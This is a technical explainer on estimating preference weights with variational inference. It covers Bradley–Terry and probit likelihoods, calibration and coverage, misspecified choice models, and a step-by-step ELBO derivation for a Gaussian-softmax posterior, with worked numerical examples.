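# Variational inference over preference weights: how the estimates are made and when they are overconfident

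## Preference weights, posteriors and calibration

Preference inference uses evidence such as choices, ratings or corrections to estimate what a person wants. When several objectives compete, it usually estimates a set of preference weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to one and measure how much each objective matters to that person. Market researchers, decision analysts and AI developers all make such estimates. A useful estimate includes both a best guess at the weights and how far off that guess may be.

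Variational inference is a fast way to estimate preference weights and the uncertainty in them. It approximates a probability distribution that is too hard to compute by fitting a simpler one. In one common version, the simpler distribution is a Gaussian (a bell curve, here in several dimensions). The softmax function then turns each draw from it into a set of weights by exponentiating every entry and dividing by the sum of the results. The estimated weights are often good, but the stated uncertainty is less dependable and can be much too small.

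### From outcomes to one utility

Take a person who has a parcel to send and cares about cost, speed and safety. Score each delivery option from 0 to 1 on each objective, with higher always better, so that a cheap option has a high cost score. Option A is cheap and a little risky, x = (0.9, 0.6, 0.4). Option B is dear and safe, x = (0.4, 0.5, 0.9). If the person's weights are ω = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the utility of an option is the weighted sum of its scores:

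⟨ω, x⟩ = ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃

This comes to 0.56 for A and 0.68 for B, so B is better for this person. If the weights on cost and safety were swapped, A would be better, by 0.71 to 0.53. The set of all possible weight vectors is the simplex. With three objectives it is a triangle, and each corner represents a person who cares about only one objective.

The same formula appears in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) as the linear case of combining several rewards into one, and *Multi-Attribute Bayesian Optimization With Interactive Preference Learning* (2019) describes linear functions as the most widely used parametric family of utilities. The formula assumes that trade-offs are constant. For the person above, 0.1 of extra safety is worth 0.25 of cost score, however safe the option already is. The formula also cannot represent someone who dislikes an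 objective, because no weight can be negative.

Banning negative weights can make predictions much worse when users have opposing preferences. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic population in which users disagreed about which response was better in 37% of pairs. With a single reward direction, a method that keeps weights on the simplex predicted unseen choices at chance (0.51), while a method that allows weights of either sign reached 0.89. With two directions, the simplex method also reached 0.89. So if some people want long answers and others want short ones, a simplex method needs both "long" and "short" in its list of objectives.

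### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Nobody observes ω directly. A system observes choices and works backwards with Bayes' rule, which combines a prior p(ω), the plausibility of each weight vector before any evidence, with a likelihood p(D | ω), the probability of the observed choices D if ω were the truth. The result is the posterior:

p(ω | D) = p(D | ω) p(ω) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | ω) p(ω) dω

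*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) follows this scheme, placing a prior density over the simplex and updating it after each answer to a pairwise question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, start from a uniform prior and use the Bradley–Terry likelihood, in which better options are chosen more often but not always. The probability of choosing B over A is 1 / (1 + exp(−β⟨ω, x_B − x_A⟩)), where the rationality coefficient β sets how strongly choices follow utility.

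For example, suppose only three weight vectors are possible, all equally probable at the start, and β = 10. The person chooses B, and later chooses B again from an identical pair.

| Candidate weights (cost, speed, safety) | Prior | Probability of choosing B | Posterior after one choice | Posterior after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 33% | 14% | 11% | 3% |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 33% | 42% | 31% | 22% |
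| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 33% | 77% | 58% | 75% |

Under this model, even someone known to have the safety-minded weights picks A 23% of the time. That randomness remains no matter how much the system learns. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that report their own uncertainty, uses the standard terms "aleatoric uncertainty" for irreducible noise in the data and "epistemic uncertainty" for lack of knowledge about the reward behind the data. The posterior over ω measures epistemic uncertainty.

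The whole posterior is worth keeping, not just its peak, because its spread shows how likely the best estimate is to rank two options wrongly. Suppose the best estimate puts B ahead of A by 0.12 in utility. If the standard deviation of that lead is 0.04 and the distribution is roughly normal, the chance that A is the better option is about 0.1%. If the standard deviation is 0.12, the chance is 16%. A system that stores only the 0.12 cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot determine when asking the person a question would be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues use the spread in this way to select their next question. They also point out that a posterior tolerates mistaken answers. A method that discards every weight vector inconsistent with some answer will lose the true one after a single mistake, whereas Bayes' rule only lowers its probability.

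### Why the exact posterior needs a stand-in

The denominator p(D) is a sum of three terms when there are three candidates, but it becomes an integral when every point of the simplex is a candidate. The integrand includes a product of logistic curves, one for each answer. Some pairs of prior and likelihood are conjugate, meaning that the posterior has the same form as the prior and the integral has a known answer. Wang and colleagues note that their pair is not conjugate, so the posterior has no closed form. This is an old problem in the study of consumer choice. *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit* (Revelt and Train, 1999) approximates a similar integral by averaging over random draws.

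With three objectives, the posterior could be computed on a grid. Steps of 0.01 give 5,151 points on the simplex, which a laptop can handle almost instantly, but with ten objectives the same steps give more than four trillion. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior by moving randomly through the space, scales better, but Wang and colleagues say it needs tens of thousands of iterations. They wanted a method that finishes in under a second because their questioning policy runs a new inference for each hypothetical answer it evaluates.

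Variational inference swaps the integral for an optimisation. It picks a family of manageable distributions and looks for the member q, the variational posterior, that lies closest to the exact posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(ω) log [ q(ω) / p(ω | D) ] dω

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal (*Frequentist Asymptotics of Variational Laplace*, 2025). The order of the distributions matters, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. If q is the uniform distribution over the three candidates and p is their posterior after one choice, KL(q ‖ p) is 0.215 and KL(p ‖ q) is 0.179. Variational inference usually minimises KL(q ‖ p).

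The formula contains the exact posterior, which nobody can compute, so variational inference instead maximizes the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which needs only q, the prior and the likelihood. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) shows that log p(D) equals the ELBO plus the KL divergence from q to the exact posterior. Changing q cannot change log p(D), so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. In the parcel example after one choice, log p(D) is −0.815 and the ELBO of the uniform q is −1.030, and the difference is the same 0.215 as the divergence. The divergence rarely reaches zero in practice, because the chosen family is usually too simple to contain the exact posterior.

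### What calibration means

An interval for a weight has a stated level, such as 95%. Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. A method is calibrated if coverage matches the stated level for every level, including 50% and 80%. *Uncertainty calibration in Bayesian M/EEG source imaging* (2026), on locating brain activity from sensors on the head, plots coverage against the stated level. The method is overconfident where the curve falls below the diagonal, because the true value is covered less often than stated, and underconfident where the curve rises above it.

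Understating a posterior's standard deviation can greatly reduce the coverage of its intervals. Suppose the correct posterior for the safety weight is roughly normal, with mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.10. The correct 95% interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.70. If an approximation reports half the correct standard deviation, its 95% interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60 and has only about a 67% chance of containing the weight.

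Coverage is an average, so it depends on which people are included. Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, average over true values and data drawn together from the model, which here means drawing a person's weights from the prior and then that person's answers from the likelihood. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026) proves that the exact posterior is always calibrated under this definition, however the regions are chosen. But real people's weights are not drawn from the analyst's prior. Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025), in *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, show that the guarantee can fail when the assumed prior differs from the process that produces the true values, even if every integral is exact. They recommend a stricter standard, coverage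 of at least the stated level for every fixed true value, which then holds for any mix of people if the likelihood is right. Average coverage can also hide differences between users, since 95% overall could mean 98% for half of them and 92% for the rest.

Calibration is separate from the accuracy of the point estimate. The two intervals for the safety weight above have the same centre, so any score computed only from the centre is the same for both. *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference* (2016) shows a real variational fit that recovers the posterior mean correctly but is still over-confident. An estimate can also be calibrated but uninformative. Falkiewicz and colleagues observe that the prior itself is calibrated. If weights really are uniform over the three-objective simplex, the interval from 0.01 to 0.84 contains the safety weight of 95% of people, but it is so wide that it is almost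 useless. A coverage figure is therefore weak evidence of a good approximation unless the width of the intervals is also known.

Predicting choices accurately is different from recovering the weights. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) analyzes the two goals separately, and the parcel example shows why. The weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.02, 0.60, 0.38) both put B ahead of A by exactly 0.12, so they give the same 77% for that choice and agree on every other pair with the same trade-off. A test made only of such pairs cannot distinguish them, even though the second person cares twice as much about speed as the first. If each person is offered a swap that gives up 0.5 in cost to gain 0.5 in speed, the model gives a 62% chance of acceptance under the first weights and 95% under the second. Accurate predictions on past questions are therefore weak evidence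 about the weights unless those questions varied the trade-offs.

### One person, many people, and change over time

"Uncertainty about preferences" can refer to three things, and a single reported standard deviation may combine them. The first is uncertainty about a particular person's weights, which are assumed to be fixed. The second is variation between people, which remains however precisely each person's weights are estimated. The third is change in one person's weights from month to month.

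Revelt and Train separate uncertainty about a customer's tastes from differences in taste between customers. They estimate one distribution of tastes for the whole population and then use Bayes' rule to estimate a narrower distribution for each customer from that customer's choices. They tested this in a simulation with 300 customers per data set and known true tastes, where each varying coefficient had a population variance of 1. (These coefficients are unconstrained numbers, not weights on a simplex.) The average error in a customer's estimated coefficient was 0.8 with no choices observed, about 0.72 after one choice, 0.45 after ten, 0.35 after twenty and 0.25 after fifty. For one illustrated customer, ten choices cut the variance from 1 to 0.33. After ten choices, the standard deviation of the estimates across customers was about 0.82, which is a variance of 0.67. The two variances add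 up to the original 1, as expected, because 0.67 is the variation between customers that the estimates capture and 0.33 is the remaining uncertainty about a customer's tastes. Observing more choices increases the first variance and reduces the second, while the differences between customers' true tastes stay the same.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that fitting one utility to pooled answers from people with different preferences gives a biased estimate of the population's mean utility. Suppose 30% of people favour B by 4 units of utility, 70% favour A by 1, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. B's mean utility is 0.5 higher than A's, but people choose B only 48% of the time, so a single fitted utility puts A slightly ahead.

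It is less clear how much variety a system can recover from real feedback. Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, and fitted the model to two collections of human judgements of chatbot responses, PRISM and Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, deleting every personal deviation changed accuracy on unseen choices by −0.0007 ± 0.0019. A user's own fitted direction beat another user's by 0.40 on synthetic data with planted differences, but by roughly zero on both real datasets. When they injected an artificial preference into the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83, so the method can find a strong signal with that amount of data per person. People may still disagree despite the null result, and the paper leaves open the possibility of weaker or differently encoded preferences. But the result suggests that, with ordinary chat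 feedback, a well-calibrated posterior for one user may often stay close to the population's.

Changes in preferences over time are the hardest to handle, because most models treat preferences as fixed. Wang and colleagues assume that preferences stay stable throughout the questioning. Revelt and Train assume the same across a survey, which is reasonable because customers complete it in one sitting. Over longer periods, the assumption can produce very confident but wrong estimates. Suppose a person's safety weight is 0.3 for fifty observations and 0.6 for the next fifty, and each observation measures the weight directly with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model with a flat prior and one fixed weight ends with an estimate near 0.45 and a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.49. The interval contains neither true value, and more data would narrow it further. Estimates can lag even in models that do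 update, as they did in a simulation of drifting weights in *PREFER* (2026), a system for personalised review summaries, because feedback arrived only after each interaction.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 participants, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated scenario 6–20% of the time, more often for the harder trade-offs. The Bradley–Terry model predicts some reversals even from people whose weights don't change, so the researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and measured how far the models agreed. Agreement fell modestly as the gap between sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). Fifty-five participants gave relatively unsteady answers while their fitted models stayed relatively stable, which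 looks like noise. Another 153 were unstable in both their answers and their models, and for them the error rate of an individually trained Bradley–Terry network was 16 percentage points higher than for the steadiest group.

Other evidence also suggests that a reversal doesn't always mean a person's preferences have changed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in PRISM where the same annotator had scored identical content differently. It attributed 57% of them to content that gave no plausible basis for a stable preference and 32% to preferences constructed on the spot, and classed only one case as instability in a genuine preference. Some changes in *DRACULA* (2026), a study of which actions users want from research assistants, had a clear reason. One user asked for definitions when the report was for an audience but not when reading it alone. A model with fixed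 weights has to treat that change as noise, and a model with drifting weights would treat it as drift, but the cause was a change in the user's situation. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even when collected over several sessions, rarely reveal why a person's preferences shifted, and they call for collecting people's stated reasons as well.

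## Choosing what counts as evidence of a preference

The likelihood specifies how a person's preferences produce data, so it determines what a posterior over preference weights means. Suppose a courier company's records show that a customer sent a parcel by option B. An analyst could treat the record as a choice of B over A, as one step in a longer demonstration of how the customer ships goods, or as an outcome with a certain cost, speed and safety. Each reading leads to a different likelihood, and the resulting posteriors can give more weight to different objectives. Variational inference takes the likelihood as given, so a better approximation cannot correct a badly chosen one.

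### Choices between two options

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from an assumption about noise, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, set out. Each option's utility gets a random disturbance from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), and the person picks whichever total is larger. Gaussian disturbances give the probit model instead, which Thurstone proposed in 1927:

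P(B over A) = Φ(⟨ω, x_B − x_A⟩ / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two disturbances.

The two models mostly agree, but they differ on easy questions. In the parcel example, where B leads by 0.12 and β = 10, Bradley–Terry gives B a 77% chance of being chosen, and so does the probit if both standard deviations are 0.116. If B led by 0.5, the chance of choosing A would be 0.7% under Bradley–Terry and 0.1% under the probit. So after one careless answer to such a question, the likelihood of the true weights is about six times lower under the probit than under Bradley–Terry.

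Neither model allows for a person who cannot choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) argue that being unable to choose is reasonable when objectives conflict, and that it differs from finding two options equally good. Researchers commonly discard such answers, which tends to remove the pairs in which the objectives conflict. Those pairs carry most of the information about the weights. Drago and colleagues add "incomparable" and "indifferent" as possible answers. However, they prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a convex negative log-likelihood, so an optimiser may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal.

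### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a record of someone acting in a sequence of situations. The usual likelihood is Boltzmann-rational, which means that better actions are exponentially more probable:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q_ω(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_ω(s, a′))

Q_ω(s, a) is the total weighted reward that the person can expect after taking action a in state s. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the behaviour approaches perfect optimality. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined evidence from an expert's actions with a prior to get a distribution over reward functions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, normalise over whole sequences of decisions. If the person's actions fully determine what happens, the probability of a path ξ is

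P(ξ | ω) = exp(β⟨ω, G(ξ)⟩) / Σ_ξ′ exp(β⟨ω, G(ξ′)⟩)

where G(ξ) lists the path's total return on each objective.

This has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with more options in the denominator. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses that similarity to describe several kinds of feedback as choices from a set. In a comparison, the person chooses between two paths. In a demonstration, they choose from every possible path, and in a correction, from every change they could have made to the path they were shown. In a rating, they choose a number on a scale.

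A demonstration is informative only if people with different weights would have behaved differently. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver merging into traffic under four possible reward settings. Identifying the setting with certainty would yield 1.39 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A driver who planned seven steps ahead drove much the same under all four settings, so the demonstration yielded 0.004 nats. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high, and that demonstration yielded 0.70 nats if the observer knew how far ahead the driver planned.

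### Outcomes without a denominator

A third approach takes the returns G that a person or agent ended up with and scores each weight vector ω by exp(β⟨ω, G⟩). This is the numerator of the path formula. Omitting the denominator changes the posterior because the denominator depends on ω.

Suppose there are two objectives and only two possible histories, with returns A = (5, 1) and B = (5, 0), and the system observes A. The normalised likelihood is

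exp(β(5ω₁ + ω₂)) / [exp(β(5ω₁ + ω₂)) + exp(5βω₁)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−βω₂))

The terms in ω₁ cancel. Only ω₂ remains, and the likelihood rises with it, so A is evidence that the person cares about objective 2. Without the denominator the score is exp(β(5ω₁ + ω₂)), which is highest when all the weight is on objective 1. With a uniform prior and β = 1, the posterior mean of ω₂ moves from 0.50 as follows:

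| Score | After one observation of A | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised likelihood | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Numerator only | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Both histories included the 5 units of objective 1, so we can't infer anything about the person from them. Using the numerator alone favours weights that give the outcome a high value, whether or not the person had an alternative. The result also depends on the units, so recording objective 1 in cents instead of dollars would push even more weight towards it. More data makes the error worse, and the posterior narrows around the wrong answer.

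Including a denominator helps only if it includes the right alternatives. If the alternative to A was (5, 0) but the analyst believes it was (0, 5), the log-odds of A become β(5ω₁ − 4ω₂), and the same observation becomes strong evidence for objective 1. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) is about errors of this kind.

Published methods sometimes omit the denominator too. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) infer a distribution over rewards from an expert's behaviour. They define a likelihood proportional to exp(−L), where L measures how far the expert's returns fall short of dominating the learner's. The normaliser of that likelihood can vary with the reward, but the variational bound they optimise omits it and contains only the expected L and a KL term. A reward of zero everywhere makes all returns equal, which minimises L, so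 only the prior counts against that reward. One defence is to call exp(−L) a loss function rather than a likelihood. Wu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on robot control tasks, so exp(−L) can evidently be used to train good policies. But under this defence the inferred distribution is no longer the posterior that Bayes' rule gives, and its width depends on how heavily the analyst weights L. The analyst might choose that weight by checking coverage, for instance.

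### The rationality coefficient

Even with the right alternatives in the denominator, the analyst needs a value for β. Suppose a person with two objectives answers 100 questions, each offering to give up one point of objective 1 for one point of objective 2, and accepts 64 times. Under Bradley–Terry the log-odds of accepting are β(ω₂ − ω₁), so the answers determine that product (about 0.58) but not its two factors. With a weak prior, the estimates for two assumed values of β are:

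| Assumed β | Estimate of ω₂ | 95% interval | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.58 | 0.19 |

The contrast is the difference z₂ − z₁ between two entries of the vector that the softmax turns into weights. It equals log(ω₂/ω₁), so it is zero when the weights are equal. If the person's β is really 2, assuming 6 shrinks the estimated contrast to a third of its size. The interval also shrinks to about a third, instead of widening to reflect the mistake, because a higher β makes each answer count as more precise.

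Both rows predict the next answer equally well, but they can lead to different decisions. If the person could get only 0.8 points of objective 2 for each point of objective 1, the trade would be worth making under the first row but not the second.

This ambiguity is general. Fang and colleagues prove that in a Gaussian model with unknown noise, multiplying all rewards and all noise levels by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. They add two coarse labels per response, stating whether its quality passes a low and a high threshold, and prove that these identify both the reward and its noise. When the weights lie on the simplex, a few extra questions can help to estimate β without labelling every response. If one option is better by 0.5 on every objective, it leads by 0.5 whatever the weights are, because they sum to one. Someone with β = 2 would choose it 73% of the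 time, and someone with β = 6 would choose it 95% of the time. The weakness of this method is that people may answer obvious questions more consistently than hard trade-offs.

Leaving β out of the formula is the same as setting it to 1. Wang and colleagues do this with utilities between 0 and 1, which implies that a person choosing between the best conceivable option and the worst would pick the best only 73% of the time. Most people are probably more consistent than that, and if so, the model exaggerates contrasts instead of shrinking them.

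*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compared default values of the rationality parameter β with values fitted to each type of feedback, in simulations and in a user study. Overestimating rationality could badly damage the learned reward. Fitting β to human data improved learning even when people systematically deviated from the model. When people acted very suboptimally, comparisons became more informative than demonstrations, so the fitted value also affected which type of feedback was worth requesting.

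### Answers that err together

People applying Bayes' rule usually multiply the probabilities of separate answers, as Wang and colleagues do. This assumes that the answers are independent once the weights are known. The assumption fails if something other than the weights pushes several answers the same way, for example if the person is tired, has misread the safety scale, or favours whichever option appears on the left.

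If the errors in n answers all have pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. For 40 answers with ρ = 0.1, the factor is 4.9, so the true standard deviation is about 2.2 times the reported one. A nominal 95% interval then has about 62% coverage, and the 40 answers give only as much information as about eight independent ones. Asking more questions in the same sitting hardly helps, because any number of them gives less information than 1/ρ, or ten, independent answers. With 1,000 answers, the reported standard deviation would be ten times too small.

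A correlation of 0.1 between errors is easy to miss. Within one sitting, a shared error looks the same as a preference, and only answers from other days or other question formats can separate the two. Demonstrations have the same problem, because a driver who misjudges the brakes repeats the error at every corner. If the correlation ρ is known, dividing the log-likelihood by the corresponding factor, here 4.9, gives the posterior roughly the right width.

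### When people do not choose as the model assumes

Collecting more answers averages out random errors but not systematic ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simulated labels on questions that tend to trigger 29 cognitive biases. In one test, three-quarters of the labels marked the biased answer as better. Reward models were trained on these labels with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0, and each was used to fine-tune a language model. The resulting models gave the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, compared with 42.4% before fine-tuning. With equal numbers of biased and correct labels, the figure for β = 1.0 was 47.9%. Lowering β treats every label as less reliable, but it cannot change which answer most labels favour.

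Horter and colleagues reached 67.6% by having another language model judge how likely each label was to reflect a bias, and lowering β for the suspect labels. The information about which labels were suspect came from the judge, not from the choices. The correct-answer rate rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, and by at most one point for the four it detected less than 55% of the time.

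A wrong choice model can also make a posterior worse than no inference. Chan and colleagues tested this with exact posteriors, so approximation error did not affect the results. They simulated people with various irrationalities, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence about controlling random events, in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward vectors each. They scored each posterior by its log loss, the average negative log of the probability it gives to the true reward. A uniform prior would score log 64, or 4.16. Treating systematically irrational people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 could produce a confidently wrong posterior that scored worse than the prior. Assuming the right type of irrationality, even with the wrong strength, often did much better than the Boltzmann model.

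Choices can form a cycle that no utility function fits. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four responses, a, b, c and d, in which b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% of the time and c beats b 64% of the time. The average log-odds between the groups {a, b} and {c, d} favour {a, b}, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward is higher on average for {c, d}.

Researchers disagree about how much a small error in the choice model matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one result for each side. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour, and they estimate rewards by maximum likelihood. The pessimistic theorem applies to continuous actions. It shows that for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a hypothetical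 person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is so far from the estimate that the squared error exceeds half its maximum possible value. The proof makes this person strongly favour the exact actions in the dataset, but only under some distant reward. This affects such a narrow range of actions that the divergence barely changes, yet the distant reward now fits the data best.

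Real people are unlikely to be biased towards exactly the actions that were recorded. The optimistic theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature at least c. Roughly, this means that putting more weight on safety should never make a person less likely to choose the safer option. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the average divergence. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. With five actions, rewards up to 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the bound is 50, whereas a model that assumes completely random behaviour has a divergence of at most 1.6. The theorem gives a reason to expect more accurate rewards from better human models, but it doesn't provide a usable error bar for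 them.

Their experiments support the optimistic side. In three gridworlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some simulated players misjudged the engine and others were still learning. The researchers also recorded ten human players, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large reward error. However, each environment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad. Preference weights usually involve several, and an error in the choice model can shift weight from one objective to another.

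Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for the inferred reward to stay within a chosen error, and find that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. The disagreement is mostly about which departures from the model to guard against. Skalse and Abate characterise all of them, while Hong and colleagues' favourable results cover smooth departures and a few realistic biases. Nobody has a full list of human biases, so the favourable results are encouraging for familiar cases but weak evidence about other biases.

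The model of the person also affects what an analyst can infer from the data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the error in the inferred reward has guaranteed bounds that depend on how often the person visits each state. If the analyst assumes only that the person's average regret vanishes over time, there are no such general bounds, because the person need not reveal any ranking among the bad actions. Much of the precision of a Boltzmann posterior over those rankings therefore comes from assuming Boltzmann rationality.

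Defenders of simple choice models reply that these models predict well enough, and some evidence supports them. When Wang and colleagues made 10% of the answers in their experiments biased, the average support for the correct ordering of two options fell only from 0.936 to 0.907. With 20% biased, it fell to 0.882. That may be enough for a system that only has to rank similar options.

Systematic error affects intervals more than rankings, because intervals narrow as data accumulates while the error stays the same size. Suppose a wrong choice model shifts the estimated safety weight by 0.02. After 100 answers, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the 95% interval still contains the true weight 93% of the time. After 2,500 answers, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the interval contains the true weight only 48% of the time, although the estimate is no further from the truth.

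## Building the approximation: a Gaussian, a softmax and a lower bound

Once an analyst has chosen a likelihood, variational inference needs a family of distributions over the simplex to search. Gaussians are easy to sample and differentiate, but a Gaussian placed directly on the weights would allow negative weights and weights that don't sum to one. The usual solution is to place the Gaussian on an unconstrained vector and turn each draw into valid weights. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction in Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), in which a simulated agent adjusts its priorities as its circumstances change.

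The unconstrained vector is the latent z, with one entry for each of the d objectives. The construction has three parts:

- Prior: z ~ N(0, I), so every entry is an independent standard normal.
- Variational posterior: q(z) = N(μ, diag(σ²)), so every entry has its own mean and standard deviation.
- Weights: ω = softmax(z), which means ω_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

In the parcel example, z = (0, 0.41, 0.92) gives the weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The contrast z₃ − z₁ = 0.92 is the log of the ratio 0.5/0.2. Fitting q means choosing 2d numbers, six in this case. Because the entries of z are independent under q, its uncertainty can be wrong even at its best fit.

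### The lower bound, line by line

The aim is to bring q close to p(z | D), the exact posterior over the latent. The KL divergence between them is

KL(q ‖ p(z | D)) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z | D)]

where E_q is the average over draws from q. Bayes' rule gives log p(z | D) = log p(D | z) + log p(z) − log p(D). Substitute this, and move log p(D) out of the average because it does not depend on z:

KL(q ‖ p(z | D)) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z)] − E_q[log p(D | z)] + log p(D)

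The first term on the right is the KL divergence from q to the prior. Rearranging gives

log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | z)] − KL(q ‖ p(z)) + KL(q ‖ p(z | D))

The last term is never negative, so the other two cannot add up to more than log p(D). They are the evidence lower bound:

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | z)] − KL(q ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when q puts more probability on latents that make the observed choices probable. The second penalises q for moving away from the prior. Some methods multiply this penalty by a KL weight other than 1, which changes what the fitted q means. Cao and colleagues derive their objective in the same way, but their likelihood is the score exp(β⟨ω, G⟩) without a denominator, so their first term is β times the expected utility.

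The penalty has a closed form. For a single entry, the average of log q(z) under q is −½ log 2π − log σ − ½, and the average of log p(z) is −½ log 2π − ½(μ² + σ²). Subtracting the second from the first and adding up the entries gives

KL(q ‖ p(z)) = ½ Σ_k (μ_k² + σ_k² − 1 − 2 log σ_k)

This is zero when every μ_k is 0 and every σ_k is 1. For μ = (−0.5, 0, 0.5) and every σ_k = 0.5, it is 1.20 nats. So this q has a higher ELBO than the prior only if its expected log-likelihood is more than 1.20 nats higher.

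### Fitting one person's choices

The expected log-likelihood has no closed form here, because z passes through a softmax, a weighted sum and a logistic curve. Averaging over random draws gives an estimate of it, but the optimiser also needs to know how the average changes with μ and σ. Reparameterised sampling makes that possible. Draw ε from N(0, I), which never changes, and set

z = μ + σ ⊙ ε

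where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This z has the distribution q, and for a given ε it is an ordinary function of μ and σ. Raising μ_k by a small amount raises z_k by the same amount, and raising σ_k raises z_k by ε_k times as much. The chain rule does the rest.

For a person who has answered n pairwise questions, let d_i be the scores of the chosen option minus the scores of the rejected one in question i. The whole algorithm is then:

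1. Set every μ_k to 0 and every log σ_k to 0, so that q starts at the prior. Working with log σ keeps σ positive.
2. Draw ε from N(0, I) and compute z = μ + σ ⊙ ε.
3. Compute ω = softmax(z).
4. Add up the log-likelihood of the answers, −Σ_i log(1 + exp(−β⟨ω, d_i⟩)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a few draws, average the results and subtract the closed-form KL term. This is an estimate of the ELBO.
6. Differentiate the estimate with respect to μ and log σ, and take a small step uphill.
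7. Return to step 2 until the ELBO, averaged over many steps, stops rising.
8. Draw several thousand latents from the final q, turn each into weights, and report the means and intervals of those weights.

Suppose someone chose the safe parcel option B over the cheap option A, with β = 10, d = (−0.5, −0.1, 0.5) and a draw of ε = (−0.5, 0.2, 0.8). At the start z equals ε, so the weights are (0.15, 0.30, 0.55), the probability of choosing B is 0.84 and its log is −0.17. The derivative of this log-likelihood with respect to z_k is β(1 − P)ω_k(d_k − ⟨ω, d⟩), where P is the probability of the observed choice, and it comes to (−0.16, −0.13, 0.28). The KL term has zero slope at the prior, so a first step of size 0.1 moves μ to (−0.016, −0.013, 0.028).

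A single draw gives a noisy direction. The mirror-image draw, ε = (0.5, −0.2, −0.8), puts most of the weight on cost and gives the choice of B a probability of only 0.09. Its derivatives are (−1.37, 0.34, 1.03), which are several times larger in magnitude than the original draw's for cost and safety and have the opposite sign for speed. The noise averages out over many steps, so a few draws per step are usually enough. Cao and colleagues use between one and eight.

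### Shifting every entry leaves the weights unchanged

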